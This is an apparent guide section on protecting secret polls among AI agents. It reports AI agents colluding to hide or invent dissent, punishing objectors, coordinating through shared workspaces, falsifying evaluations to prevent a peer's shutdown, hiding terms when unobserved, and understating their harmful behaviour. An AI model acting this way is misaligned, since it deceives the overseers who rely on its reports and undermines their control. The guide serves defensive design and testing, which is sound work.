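How well such a threat works depends on what the objectors expect of one another. If another agent is going to object anyway, one more objection doesn't change the punishment. Suppose each of the other eight objectors has a 50% chance of voting "yes". The chance that all eight stay silent is only 0.4%, so objecting raises an agent's risk of punishment by just 0.4 percentage points. If each has only a 10% chance of voting "yes", objecting raises the risk by 43 points. The threat is therefore strongest in a group whose members underestimate how much dissent there is. It is also stronger for copies that expect to vote alike, since none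 of them can count on another to object first.

If the poll published only whether at least five agents object, the coalition could not react to a single objection. It could instead threaten to punish everyone if the poll reaches five. As with a reward for keeping objections below five, an objector's vote then matters only if exactly four of the other eight objectors vote "yes". The chance of that is 27% if each of them has a 50% chance of voting "yes", but only 0.5% if each has a 10% chance. A threshold helps most when agents expect few "yes" votes, and it can make the threat stronger when they expect many.

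Hard garbling also weakens a threat to punish any "yes". In a poll of 40 with a garbling rate of 20%, about eight "yes" votes would be recorded even if nobody objected. The threat would give agents no reason to stay silent, because silence would not prevent the punishment. The coalition could instead punish only unusually high totals. Random variation would easily hide one real objection, which adds less than one vote to the expected total, but nine would raise it to about 15 and probably be noticeable.

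The more direct remedy is to make retaliation harder. The organiser could suspend exclusions, shutdown requests and performance reviews for a period around the poll, and have someone outside the group decide any that can't wait. It could also compare how often agents helped one another before and after the poll. This might reveal a coalition that had stopped helping 12 of its 40 colleagues, although one that waited a few weeks to retaliate would be harder to catch.

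These protections work only if someone has the power and the will to enforce them. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues similarly conclude that the safety of human whistleblowers often depends less on technology than on whether a regulator is strong enough to protect them. Outsiders could report threats through the same private channel they use to report offers to buy votes, and the organiser should be ready to postpone the poll until it has dealt with a threat.

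## Limiting coordinated false answers

A secret ballot protects agents that lie for the coalition as well as those that defy it. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier show that a ballot contains a 0 or a 1, but not that the vote is the voter's honest answer. Coalition members can therefore vote falsely without being caught, even if every safeguard described so far works perfectly.

### How far a coalition can move the result

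If the coalition holds a share *c* of the votes and a share *d* of the outsiders object, honest outsiders contribute (1 − *c*)*d* to the reported share of dissent. The coalition adds nothing if all its members vote "no" and adds *c* if they all vote "yes", so reported dissent can range from (1 − *c*)*d* to (1 − *c*)*d* + *c*. In the poll of 40 agents, *c* is 70% and *d* is 75%, so reported dissent can range from 22.5% to 92.5%, or from nine "yes" votes to 37.

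At the low end, the coalition is hiding dissent, possibly including its own. If its members disliked the rule as often as the outsiders do, 21 of them would object, and honest answers would total 30 objections.

At the high end, the coalition is inventing dissent. It might want to get rid of a rule that restrains its members, such as the approval rule, or to discredit the poll. If 37 of 40 agents object to that rule and the organiser then finds that approvals take two minutes and have delayed nothing, the organiser will probably take the next poll less seriously, even if the objections in it are real.

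The coalition can add false votes but cannot remove honest ones. If the organiser publishes only whether at least five agents object, the nine objecting outsiders are enough to pass the threshold, whatever the coalition does. But the coalition's 28 members could also pass it when no outsider objects. A threshold of 29 would prevent that, but the 12 outsiders could never reach it alone. A threshold resists both kinds of lie only if it is higher than the number of colluders and no higher than the number of honest objectors. With nine honest objectors, such a threshold exists only if the coalition has at most eight members.

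An organiser can use the same reasoning to interpret a total. If there are at most five colluders, at least four of nine "yes" votes must be honest, but if there could be as many as 28, all nine could be false.

### When noise multiplies a lie

Some privacy methods give each liar more than one vote's worth of influence. In the earlier example of Warner's randomised response, the organiser corrects for the pointer by subtracting 25 percentage points from the share of "yes" answers and doubling the result. A colluder that ignores the pointer and always says "yes" counts as 1.5 "yes" votes, and one that always says "no" counts as minus half a "yes" vote. On average, 18 such "no" answers would cancel all nine honest objections. No number of false votes could do that in an ordinary ballot.

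Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that this weakness is general. They study surveys in which each person randomises their own answer before sending it. If *m* of *n* people only lie about their opinion, they can shift the result by at most *m*/*n*. If they also ignore the randomising procedure, they can shift it by about *m*/(ε*n*), where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. By the same formulas, this shift exceeds the ordinary random error once *m* is more than about √*n*, or roughly six people in a poll of 40. No survey of this kind can avoid the problem unless the organiser and respondents exchange several rounds of messages.

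When a poll estimates how often people choose each option, the possible distortion also grows with roughly the square root of the number of options, so a list of 100 reasons would multiply it by about ten.

Cheu and colleagues recommend either forcing participants to randomise honestly, for instance with software that can prove what it is running, or using cryptography so that nobody has to randomise their own answer. With hard garbling or noise added to an encrypted total, a false answer counts as only one vote, provided the system makes the random choices correctly.

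### Voting alike without a message

Copies of a model may vote alike without any plan. In game theory, tacit coordination means making matching choices without communicating, often by picking whichever option stands out.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening. Some prompts asked the model only to pick an option, while others promised a reward for picking the same one as an unseen partner. The table shows how often two answers matched, on a scale where random choice scores about 1. The Llama and Qwen columns each combine several large models from one family.

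| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more often when they were trying to match. The models agreed nearly as often when they weren't asked to match, so most of their agreement seems to come from similar preferences rather than from reasoning about a partner. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer didn't help it match. It often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. An organiser can remove that cue by showing each agent the options in a different random order.

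Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies more directly in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They had 13 models play about 53,000 games, telling each player only that the others ran the same model. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, and 0 meant the result of the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, a standard benchmark for players who cannot coordinate. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The 11 smaller open-weight models did best when both players gained by making the same choice. When the players had to choose differently, several of these models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies tended to make the same choice.

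The smaller models did poorly in games between two teams of two or three agents each. When the teams had to make similar choices from two options, the best score was 0.13, and eight of the 11 models scored below zero. With three options, almost every score was negative. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of the team games to save money, so the results don't show how well 28 copies of a strong model would coordinate.

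Knowing that the other player is a copy can even make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell the other which it is. The players have never agreed on what the light means, so the first player's best strategy is to pay a fee to reveal the animal instead. GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time with an unspecified partner, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was a copy. When told this, it switched the light on for both animals, so its partner could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

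Models from different developers also chose opposite codes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and considered that the natural reading.

A coalition hiding dissent has an easier task than these players, since "no" is the obvious vote and everyone can cast it. Inventing a believable amount of dissent is harder. Without messages or assigned roles, copies may find it difficult to split their votes so that, for example, only 12 of 28 members object.

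### Shared judgement, collusion and overlooked channels

If ten copies of an AI agent all vote "no", their ballots don't show whether they honestly agree, are each guessing what the others will do, or are following a plan.

One way to check for collusion is to ask the same question of fresh copies of the agents, with no memories of the group and no reason to please it. If the copies also answer "no", shared judgement could explain the vote. If most of them object instead, something in the group may have changed the answer, whether collusion or honest experience of the rule.

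Agents that appear to coordinate without messages may also have found a channel that the organiser overlooked. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different halves of a calculation and two others unrelated problems. Each agent could use a storage space described as part of its own workspace. The instructions didn't mention other agents, but in the main condition all four shared the same space.

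When agents shared a workspace, the two that each held half of a calculation both reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in an independently built version. They never both did when each agent had a private space. Coordination also depended on an innocent-looking instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Agents running GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs with the instruction, but in only one of 50 without it. Before a poll, an organiser should therefore separate the agents' caches, scratch folders and memory services as well as close message boards.

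### False reports to protect a colleague

Agents may also give false answers to protect another agent, even without a coalition. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, tested eight models. In some tests, a model had to evaluate another AI agent that would be shut down if it scored too low. Models introduced errors into their evaluations to protect the other agent, without being told to.

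One of the researchers told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the instructions also did not stress the importance of achieving a goal. That matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when their instructions lacked such language.

A later replication with five of the models mostly confirmed that they protected agents more after working well with them, though the size of the effect sometimes differed considerably. The replication also tested four models with a human employee, who would be fired for a low score, in place of the AI agent. Across these models, the protection did not differ significantly between humans and AI agents, so it does not appear to come from a special loyalty to other AIs.

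These experiments involved named evaluations rather than secret votes, so they don't show how often agents would lie in a poll. They do suggest that "Should we shut down this agent?" is a riskier question than "Has this rule delayed your work?" An organiser that needs to judge an agent's performance should check its work directly.

### Paying for honest answers

Economists have designed payments that are meant to reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest pays people for giving the same answer as someone else, which rewards guessing what most people will say. For example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because others are unlikely to know the exact species.

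Suppose each agent in the poll of 40 earns a point if its vote matches that of another agent chosen at random. The coalition's 28 members and the three outsiders without an objection vote "no". An outsider with an objection would have a 21% chance of earning the point if it voted "yes" and a 79% chance if it voted "no", so the scoring rule would reward it for hiding its dissent.

Peer prediction pays people for answers that help to predict what others will say. For example, if one reviewer likes a paper, another should be more likely to like it too. The payment depends on how common each answer was expected to be, so matching another reviewer on an unusual answer can earn more. A reviewer does best by answering honestly when everyone else does, but a group that agrees on its answers in advance can earn at least as much by lying.

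Under the Bayesian truth serum, each agent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In principle, this suits a group that underestimates its own dissent. Suppose 75% of agents honestly object, but the group predicts on average that only 40% will. Objections are then about 1.9 times as common as predicted and non-objections only about 0.4 times, so the objectors earn more.

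A coalition can reverse this by lying in both answers. Suppose its 28 members vote "no" but predict that 90% of agents will vote "yes". The outsiders vote honestly and predict 40%, as before. The average prediction for "no" is then 25%, while the actual share is 77.5%, or 3.1 times as high. "Yes" gets 0.3 times its predicted share. The full formula uses logarithms and deducts points for poor predictions, so the false predictions lower the members' scores. If the vote and the prediction carry equal weight and the logarithms are in base 2, each member still earns 0.34 points, while each objecting outsider loses 1.75.

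People also learn to exploit such payments. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which players repeatedly reported a signal and earned peer-prediction payments. These players soon settled on false reports that paid better, while players who received a flat fee were more honest. However, the experiment favoured the flat fee because cheating was easy and honesty took no effort.

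Simply telling people that honesty will maximise their reward seems to make their answers more honest. In one study, people who would really have to give up the money donated 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% when researchers told them that honest answers would earn more. Lehmann warns that the claim may be false, since it depends on the other participants also being honest. AI agents might work this out and then have reason to distrust the organiser's other promises.

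Tests with language models also suggest that these payments fail when many agents lie. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored four agents by how much each one's answer helped a separate model predict the others' answers. With Mistral-7B as the scoring model, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest agents, but deceivers scored better once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller scoring model, honest agents still scored better when half the group were deceivers, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The agents gave long answers to factual questions, and a "yes" or "no" would give a scoring model far less information.

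*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a payment based on how consistently two agents' answers vary together over many questions. However, a coalition that swapped every "yes" and "no" would earn the same as if it had told the truth.

These payments also conflict with ballot secrecy, because each one depends on how a particular agent answered, so the amount an agent receives can serve as a receipt for its vote. A flat reward for taking part, or no reward, looks safer in a secret poll that may have a large coalition.

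### Mixing voters from different developers

Research on panels of AI judges suggests that voters from different developers would judge a rule only slightly more independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when unanimous, the panel was wrong about 9% of the time.

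Kohli estimates that *n* judges are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore worth 2.18 votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two votes by this measure, and between 2.3 and 3.8 by a measure based on how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion.

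*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If these correlations held in the poll of 40, the 40 agents together would be worth about 2.5 independent votes if ten came from each of four families, 1.8 if all came from one family, and only 2.8 if each came from a different family.

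Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

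An organiser that can choose its voters should look for models that make different mistakes, rather than simply inviting the strongest. Li and colleagues replaced at most two members in panels of five or seven, which increased the panels' diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy. The removed models were individually among the best, but duplicated one another's judgements.

All of these studies used questions that researchers could score against an outcome or human answers. Votes based on an agent's own experience, such as whether the rule has delayed its work, are probably more independent, because even copies can have different experiences. A mix of developers does not reduce the share of votes held by a coalition that spans every family, like the coalition of 28.

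### Drawing voters at random

Random sampling doesn't reduce the coalition's expected share either. If the organiser draws ten of the 40 agents, the sample will have on average seven coalition members and three outsiders. The chance that outsiders form a majority is only about 2.6%. Sampling also shrinks the anonymity set from 12 to about three, so in this poll it does more harm than good.

Sampling is more useful when the group is large and the coalition is small but eager to vote. Suppose 5% of 10,000 agents are colluding. If the organiser invites volunteers, all 500 colluders may answer while most other agents ignore the poll. If the organiser instead polls a random sample of 200 and nearly everyone selected votes, the chance that colluders cast more than 10% of the votes is about one in a thousand. The organiser should fix the register before announcing the question, so that the coalition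 can't launch extra copies to raise its odds of selection. It should also let others check that the draw was random.

### Counting each family as one voice

Giving each model family one vote is another defence against extra copies, because launching 100 more agents of the same model would not add a vote. It works well when the coalition comes from a single family. If all 28 members belonged to one family and the 12 outsiders were split equally among three others, the coalition would control one vote in four instead of 70% of the votes.

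It works badly in the poll of 40, where the coalition has seven of the ten agents in each family. If the majority decides each family's vote, all four families vote "no objection" and the nine honest objections disappear. Publishing the count within each family would restore them, but it would also expose some of the objectors, as explained earlier.

Families can also be hard to define. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from Writer, chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Counting these models separately might give two votes to what is almost one judge. But counting copies as one vote would lose the payroll agent's answer if the other agents in its family had never had to wait for an approval.

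An organiser could use the family rule for general judgements, such as whether a policy is fair, and count agents individually when asking about their own experience. It should choose the rule before the poll, because choosing afterwards would let it pick the result it prefers.

### Treating the result as a reason to investigate

None of these methods can identify which votes are honest, so a poll that may include a large coalition should not be the only basis for a decision. If at least five agents object to the approval rule, the organiser can check records of how long approvals take, which jobs they delayed and what went wrong before the rule existed. These records are much harder to fake than a vote, provided the coalition can't edit them.

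A low threshold suits this purpose because the coalition can't stop nine honest objectors from triggering a review. But the coalition can also trigger reviews with false objections, and repeated false alarms would waste the organiser's time and make it less willing to respond. The organiser can save time by starting with a short check of the records and going further only if it finds a problem.

The organiser should be particularly careful with rules that restrain the agents themselves. A coalition that wants to rerun jobs without approval has a reason to invent objections to the approval rule, so even 37 "yes" votes would not justify suspending it before a review. A low count doesn't show that the rule is harmless either, because outsiders may have stayed silent out of fear and coalition members may have hidden their objections. The organiser should therefore examine important rules from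 time to time, even when no poll has indicated a problem.

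## Testing the poll and showing voters that it is secret

An organiser can hide every vote and still collect dishonest answers, because an agent that doubts that the ballot is secret will vote as if others could see its choice. The organiser therefore has to test whether the poll works and give voters good reason to believe that it is secret.

### What doubt does to human voters

Many people doubt the secrecy of ballots that have worked for generations. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2012) found that 25% of Americans did not believe their choices stayed secret, and social pressure seemed to affect the doubters' votes more than other people's. The share of doubters depends on how the question is asked. In a 2010 survey described in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019), only 12% said outright that their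 votes were not secret, but 36% thought politicians, union officials or employers could find out how they had voted without much difficulty.

People who doubt that the ballot is secret can change their vote even if nobody is tracing it. Singapore's ballot papers have serial numbers, so tracing a vote is technically possible, although there is no evidence that the government does so. Ostwald and Riambau (2021), in *Voting Behavior under Doubts of Ballot Secrecy*, estimate that 28% of voters there doubt the ballot's secrecy, and that 3% to 5% vote for the ruling party against their own preference because of it. They calculate that the opposition would otherwise have won five to 12 more seats in 2020, when it won ten of 93. The estimate relies on people admitting in an online survey that they had voted out of fear, so it could be too high or too low.

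Telling voters how their ballots are kept secret sometimes raises turnout. Before the 2010 election, Connecticut's Secretary of State sent randomly chosen voters letters explaining how the state protects ballot secrecy. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, report that the letters raised turnout among recently registered people who had never voted by 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 17.0%. Official letters that didn't mention secrecy had almost no effect on this group, and the secrecy letters had no clear effect on people who had voted before.

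The effect looks smaller in a later experiment with more than 280,000 people. *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) found that similar letters from a private group raised turnout by about one percentage point, which was not distinguishable from the effect of an ordinary reminder to vote. People may trust an official source more, but the experiment did not test that.

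An attacker can also make voters doubt that a ballot is secret without breaking its secrecy. In *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election. Those told that a broker had offered them goods for their vote thought it more likely that the broker could find out how they voted (1.22 versus 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 3). In a laboratory experiment, people who received a bribe were also more likely to vote as the briber wanted. A coalition of agents might get the same result by offering to buy votes it cannot check, or by claiming to know how people voted in the last ballot.

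If agents resemble people in this respect, agents voting for the first time will need the most reassurance, including every fresh copy with no memory of earlier polls.

### Whether models believe a promise of privacy

The models in the fruit-bowl experiment had no reason to doubt the promise of a secret ballot. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a reason to doubt a promise of privacy. They told it to pursue a hidden goal of selling gym subscriptions and warned it that evaluators sometimes make it look as though no one is watching. They then showed it a notice that nobody was saving its conversations. Kimi doubted the notice in 87 of 100 runs, and hid the unfavourable terms from the customer in only 11. A version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to seek rewards, and not told to pursue a hidden goal, doubted a similar notice in 46% of runs.

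These results don't show that ordinary models distrust promises of privacy, because Kimi's suspicion came at least partly from its instructions. Haroen and colleagues tested 13 models without such instructions, and none reliably hid its behaviour from overseers. But a coalition could give outsiders the same warning in an ordinary message. The warning would be easy to believe about a poll, because an invitation to criticise a rule in private looks a lot like a loyalty test.

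Haroen and colleagues then trained Kimi further on invented documents that explained how the company's notices worked and why nobody could fake them. Kimi's doubts fell to 10 runs in 100, and it hid the terms in 90. An organiser could presumably use the same training to make agents believe a false promise, so it should never train real voters this way and should instead give them evidence they can check.

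Testers probably can't establish whether agents trust the poll, or would vote honestly in it, just by asking them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would behave in certain ways and compared the answers with what the models did. The average correlation between the two was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour.

### What an agent can check for itself

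Published code lets an agent see how the poll is supposed to work, but the organiser might be running different code. An attestation from a trusted execution environment shows which code is running, provided the agent trusts the hardware's maker. If outside trustees hold the decryption key, the agent can check that each has signed the poll's rules, but not whether they are secretly working together.

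An agent also cannot check that nobody has kept a log, because copying a log changes nothing that the agent can see. It can detect a wrong total by comparing the total with the published ballots. It can therefore be much more certain that its vote was counted than that its vote stayed secret.

According to Gat, Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, which rules out most cryptographic systems. Gat proposes a stricter standard, that the check must work even if all the voter's software is malicious. AI agents can follow the mathematics, but they usually do so with tools on a machine that someone else operates. If that operator belongs to the coalition, it can make the tool report any proof as valid. Running the check on two machines with different owners would help, as long as the agent can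 reach both without going through its operator.

### Confirming a vote without being able to prove it

A poll can easily provide either secrecy or a count that anyone can check. Keeler and Smyth point out that a sealed box that outputs only a winner keeps every vote secret but leaves no way to check the result, while signed ballots can be fully checked but are not secret.

End-to-end verifiable voting gives each voter a receipt that hides the vote. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced such encrypted receipts in 2004, according to Ali and Murray. Voters can check that the software encrypted the vote they chose, that the encrypted ballot reached a public board, and that the total matches the ballots on the board.

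In the earlier ElGamal example, agent 2's "no" became the pair (20, 16), and the agent could prove its vote because it knew the random number, 5. Suppose separate voting software chooses that number and never reveals it. The agent keeps (20, 16) as its receipt and looks for the same pair on the board. Anyone can combine the posted ballots and check the trustees' proof that they decrypted the total correctly. After both checks, the agent knows that its ballot counted, but it cannot prove to a buyer how it voted.

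The agent also can't see whether the software encrypted a "yes" instead. The usual solution is the Benaloh challenge, which Gat describes. After the software encrypts a ballot, the agent either casts it or challenges it. If the agent challenges it, the software must reveal the random number it used, and the agent recalculates the pair to check that it contains the right vote. The agent then discards that ballot, because the random number serves as a receipt for it, and starts again.

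If the software alters five agents' votes and each agent has a 50% chance of challenging the altered ballot, the chance that nobody notices is about 3%. But agents must choose at random whether to challenge, because if every copy challenges its first ballot and casts its second, the software can alter the second with no risk. The agents should also make up the votes they use for challenges, so that a discarded ballot doesn't reveal the real vote.

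None of this helps unless voters check. Ali and Murray report that in trials a very small percentage did. If a dishonest organiser drops five ballots and each voter has a 10% chance of looking for its own, there is a 59% chance that nobody will notice. Agents have an advantage because their software can check every ballot automatically.

A coalition might discredit an honest poll by falsely complaining that its ballots are missing. Bernhard and colleagues argue that a voter whose ballot is missing should have evidence that would convince an independent party. In a poll of agents, the server could return a signed acknowledgement of each encrypted ballot. If an acknowledged ballot is not on the board, the agent can use the acknowledgement to prove its complaint, and observers can be more suspicious of complaints without one. A dishonest server might withhold acknowledgements from agents outside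 the coalition, so agents also need a second place to submit ballots.

Another design, Selene, publishes every vote next to a tracking number but keeps secret which voter each number belongs to. Jamroga and colleagues explain that voters learn their numbers only after the results are out, and that each can fake evidence that someone else's number is theirs. An agent that defied an order to vote "no" can therefore show the coercer a "no" that another agent cast. However, the number it picks may be the coercer's own, in which case the coercer would know the evidence was fake.

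This danger is severe in the poll of 40 agents, where 28 of the 31 "no" votes came from the coalition. An objector that picked a "no" vote at random would have a 90% chance of claiming a coalition member's vote. Jamroga and colleagues suggest hiding some tracking numbers, which lets a voter claim that its own is among them but prevents some voters from checking their votes. For a yes-or-no question, an encrypted total with encrypted receipts looks safer.

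### Planting known views

The organiser should test the whole system before relying on it, preferably with an outside tester and a rehearsal group of copies. The first test should check whether the poll can measure dissent when the true level is known.

The tester gives some agents an objection, with reasons, and compares the poll's total with the number of agents who were given it. That number should vary between runs and sometimes be zero, because a system that always reported nine objections would pass if the tester always chose nine agents. The tester should also ask a separate copy of each chosen agent the same question in isolation, to confirm that the agent accepted the objection.

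This test can reveal a confusing question, a counting error or agents that hide their objections even in the ballot. It can't show whether anyone could trace a vote, or whether agents would report objections they had formed themselves.

Suppose nine agents hold planted objections and about 90% of them vote "yes". Estimating that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 independent answers. That would be 16 runs if the nine agents answered independently, but agents in the same discussion influence one another. If the correlation between their answers is 0.2, nine agents count as about 3.5 independent ones under the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, and the tester needs about 40 runs.

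### Trying to name the dissenters

Next, a test team tries to identify the objectors. It gets everything a coalition would have, including copies of the outsiders' models, the task list, shared files, past messages, the published result and the coalition's own votes. In a second round, the team should also get access to the organiser's systems and logs.

The team's score is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would be right. If nine of 12 outsiders object, a team that picks an outsider at random and calls them an objector is right 75% of the time. A fairer test is adapted from the formal definition of ballot secrecy, in which two voters swap votes. The tester picks two similar outsiders, tosses a coin to decide which one gets the objection, and asks the team which it was. Guessing is then right half the time, however many outsiders object in total.

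If the team's true success rate is 60%, the tester needs about 194 runs, with one pair in each, for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rate is 55%, the tester needs about 783 runs. Even if the team is right in exactly half of 194 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 43% to 57%, so a small leak remains possible.

An average can also hide a serious leak. If the ballot completely exposes one objector in ten and reveals nothing about the others, the team will be right only 55% of the time. The tester should ask how confident the team is in each guess and score the most confident guesses separately.

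Assigning objections by coin toss makes the test fair but removes a clue that a real coalition would have, because real objections often follow from an agent's work. A second version should let agents form their own objections by working under the rule. One team sees the poll's output, and another sees everything except that output. The difference between their scores shows how much the poll itself reveals. Neither version can reveal an attack the team didn't think of, or a log that somebody will copy later.

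### Comparing public, confidential and secret answers

In the third test, each agent answers the same question three ways: openly in front of the group, privately to the organiser with its name attached, and by secret ballot. Each answer should come from a fresh copy of the agent with the same memories, because Ni and Zou found that seeing an earlier answer can strongly affect the next one.

If agents raise more objections privately with the organiser than in public, that suggests pressure from the group. If they raise still more in the secret ballot, that suggests they distrust the organiser. If they raise as many with the organiser as in the ballot, they may trust the organiser completely or may disbelieve both promises of secrecy. To find out which, the tester could borrow the method of Haroen and colleagues and train some test copies to believe that the ballot is secret. If those copies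 object more than the others, disbelief was probably holding the others back. If they don't, the tester still can't tell, because the training may have failed. Such training can also damage a model's reasoning, so the tester should train a comparison group on unrelated documents.

Detecting a rise in objections from 60% to 75% takes about 150 independent answers for each way of asking. With 12 outsiders in each run and the same correlation of 0.2, each way of asking needs about 40 runs, for a total of about 120.

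The test shows how much agents' answers depend on who can see them, but not which answer is true. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, in which a model says only how many statements in a list apply to it, so it never has to admit to a particular one. Where direct questions failed to predict behaviour, the added privacy did not help. Those questions were about the models' own conduct, though, and an agent may know more about whether it dislikes a rule than about how it behaves.

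### Telling some voters to lie

Finally, the tester repeats the planted-view test with a coalition told to lie. With nine honest objectors and 28 liars, the total should be nine or 37, depending on which way the liars vote. Another total could mean that the system gives some ballots extra weight, that some liars disobeyed or that honest agents changed their votes. A run in which the liars vote "yes" and nobody else objects should give 28, which helps to tell these explanations apart. The tester should also vary the size of the coalition to find out when the published result becomes misleading.

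If 60 runs produce no counting error, the tester can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 5% of runs like these. The test can't show how many agents in the real group are colluding.

A weakness of all four tests is that agents may recognise a rehearsal. In the sales experiment by Haroen and colleagues, Kimi identified the setting as a test in every run. Giving the rehearsal group real work and putting the poll in the middle of it should make this less likely.

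### Failures and their signs

The table is for polls in which voters check their ballots and the organiser has run the tests. Unlike most errors in the count, many breaches of secrecy leave no evidence.

| How the poll fails | Sign |
|---|---|
| The voting software changes a vote | A challenged ballot contains the wrong vote |
| The organiser drops a ballot | The voter has a signed acknowledgement, but the ballot is not on the board |
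| The organiser announces a false total | The proof of the count fails |
| The organiser asks agents different questions | Their signed copies of the question differ |
| The organiser invents voters | The register contains keys that belong to no known agent |
| A comment identifies its author | The test team matches comments to authors better than chance |
| The total itself exposes the outsiders | None in the voting records, but the organiser can calculate the risk beforehand |
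| An agent marks its ballot for a buyer | An unusual ranking or set of reasons, or none if the mark looks ordinary |
| An agent sells its vote | None, unless somebody reports the offer |
| Agents don't believe the ballot is secret | Test copies trained to believe it object more often, but the real poll shows only a low count |
| A coalition hides or invents dissent | The result conflicts with records of what the rule has done, or none if the coalition can edit them |
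| The coalition punishes dissenters | Agents stop helping certain colleagues after the poll, or none if the coalition waits |
| Trustees secretly decrypt single ballots | None |
| An operator copies an agent's log | None, unless someone uses the information openly |
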